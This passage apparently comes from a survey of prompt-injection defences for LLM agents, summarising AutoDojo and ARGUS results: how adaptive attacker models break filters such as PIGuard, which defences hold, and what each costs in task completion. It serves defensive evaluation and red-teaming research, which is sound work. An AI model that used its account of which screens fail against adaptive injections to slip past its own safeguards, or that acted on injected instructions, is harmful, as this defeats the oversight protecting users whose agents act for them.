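Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but not how they rank. Human testers are also still hard to include in a grid. More than 500 people took part, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

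Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, put adaptive attacks into a repeatable grid of ten defences, five models and six groups of agent tasks. A separate language model writes an injection, learns only how many times it worked, and tries again, for six rounds. These are four of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
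|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Screens what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Screens what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard has the best result in the fixed column and the second-worst in the adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% attack success against the same defence. They used a different agent and gave their attacker the filter's confidence score, so the gap between 28% and 71% partly reflects different threat models. AutoDojo's adaptive column may be too low in places because it excludes the fixed attacks that the search starts from. For some weak defences it is lower than the fixed column. Counting a success by either the fixed or the adaptive attack would fix this.

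A model that is easy or hard to attack can also hide the effect of a defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the fixed attack 99.7% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked excellent on it.

#### The loss of utility

On every model, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. DRIFT lowered this share from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, which tracks where information comes from, was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

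Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, lost at most 7 points and kept attack success at or below 11%. Some of AutoDojo's developers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful. Wang and colleagues tested several defences, including CaMeL and DRIFT, on three more realistic benchmarks and found none that combined strong security with strong utility.

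A single score can hide this trade-off. *ARGUS* (2026) scores a defence by multiplying the share of attacks that fail by the share of ordinary tasks completed. A defence that stops every attack but completes 35% of tasks scores 0.35, while one that lets through 30% of attacks and completes 70% of tasks scores 0.49. Someone whose agent can make payments might still prefer the first defence. *ARGUS* also reports the two shares separately, along with the tokens a defended agent uses relative to an undefended one, a useful measure of running cost.

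#### How much the user leaves to the agent

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how precisely they specify what to do. Some name the action and every detail. Others leave out a detail, as in paying a bill whose amount is in a file. Some leave the action itself open, as in doing everything on a to-do list. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases in the first group, 63.9% in the second and 87.5% in the third.

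The effect of this factor depends on the defence. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, it succeeded in at most 11% of cases for every type of task. A benchmark of mostly precise requests would therefore overstate how well filters protect someone who gives an agent a to-do list. Labelling the tasks by type requires no extra runs.

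#### Limiting the number of adaptive searches

Crossing AutoDojo's ten defences and a no-defence setting with five models and six task groups gives 330 cells, and each needs its own adaptive search because an injection that beats one defence may fail against another. Running the fixed attacks on every cell first and dropping any defence they beat takes less compute. The adaptive searches can then be limited to the remaining defences and the undefended agents, which need the same attack effort for a fair comparison.
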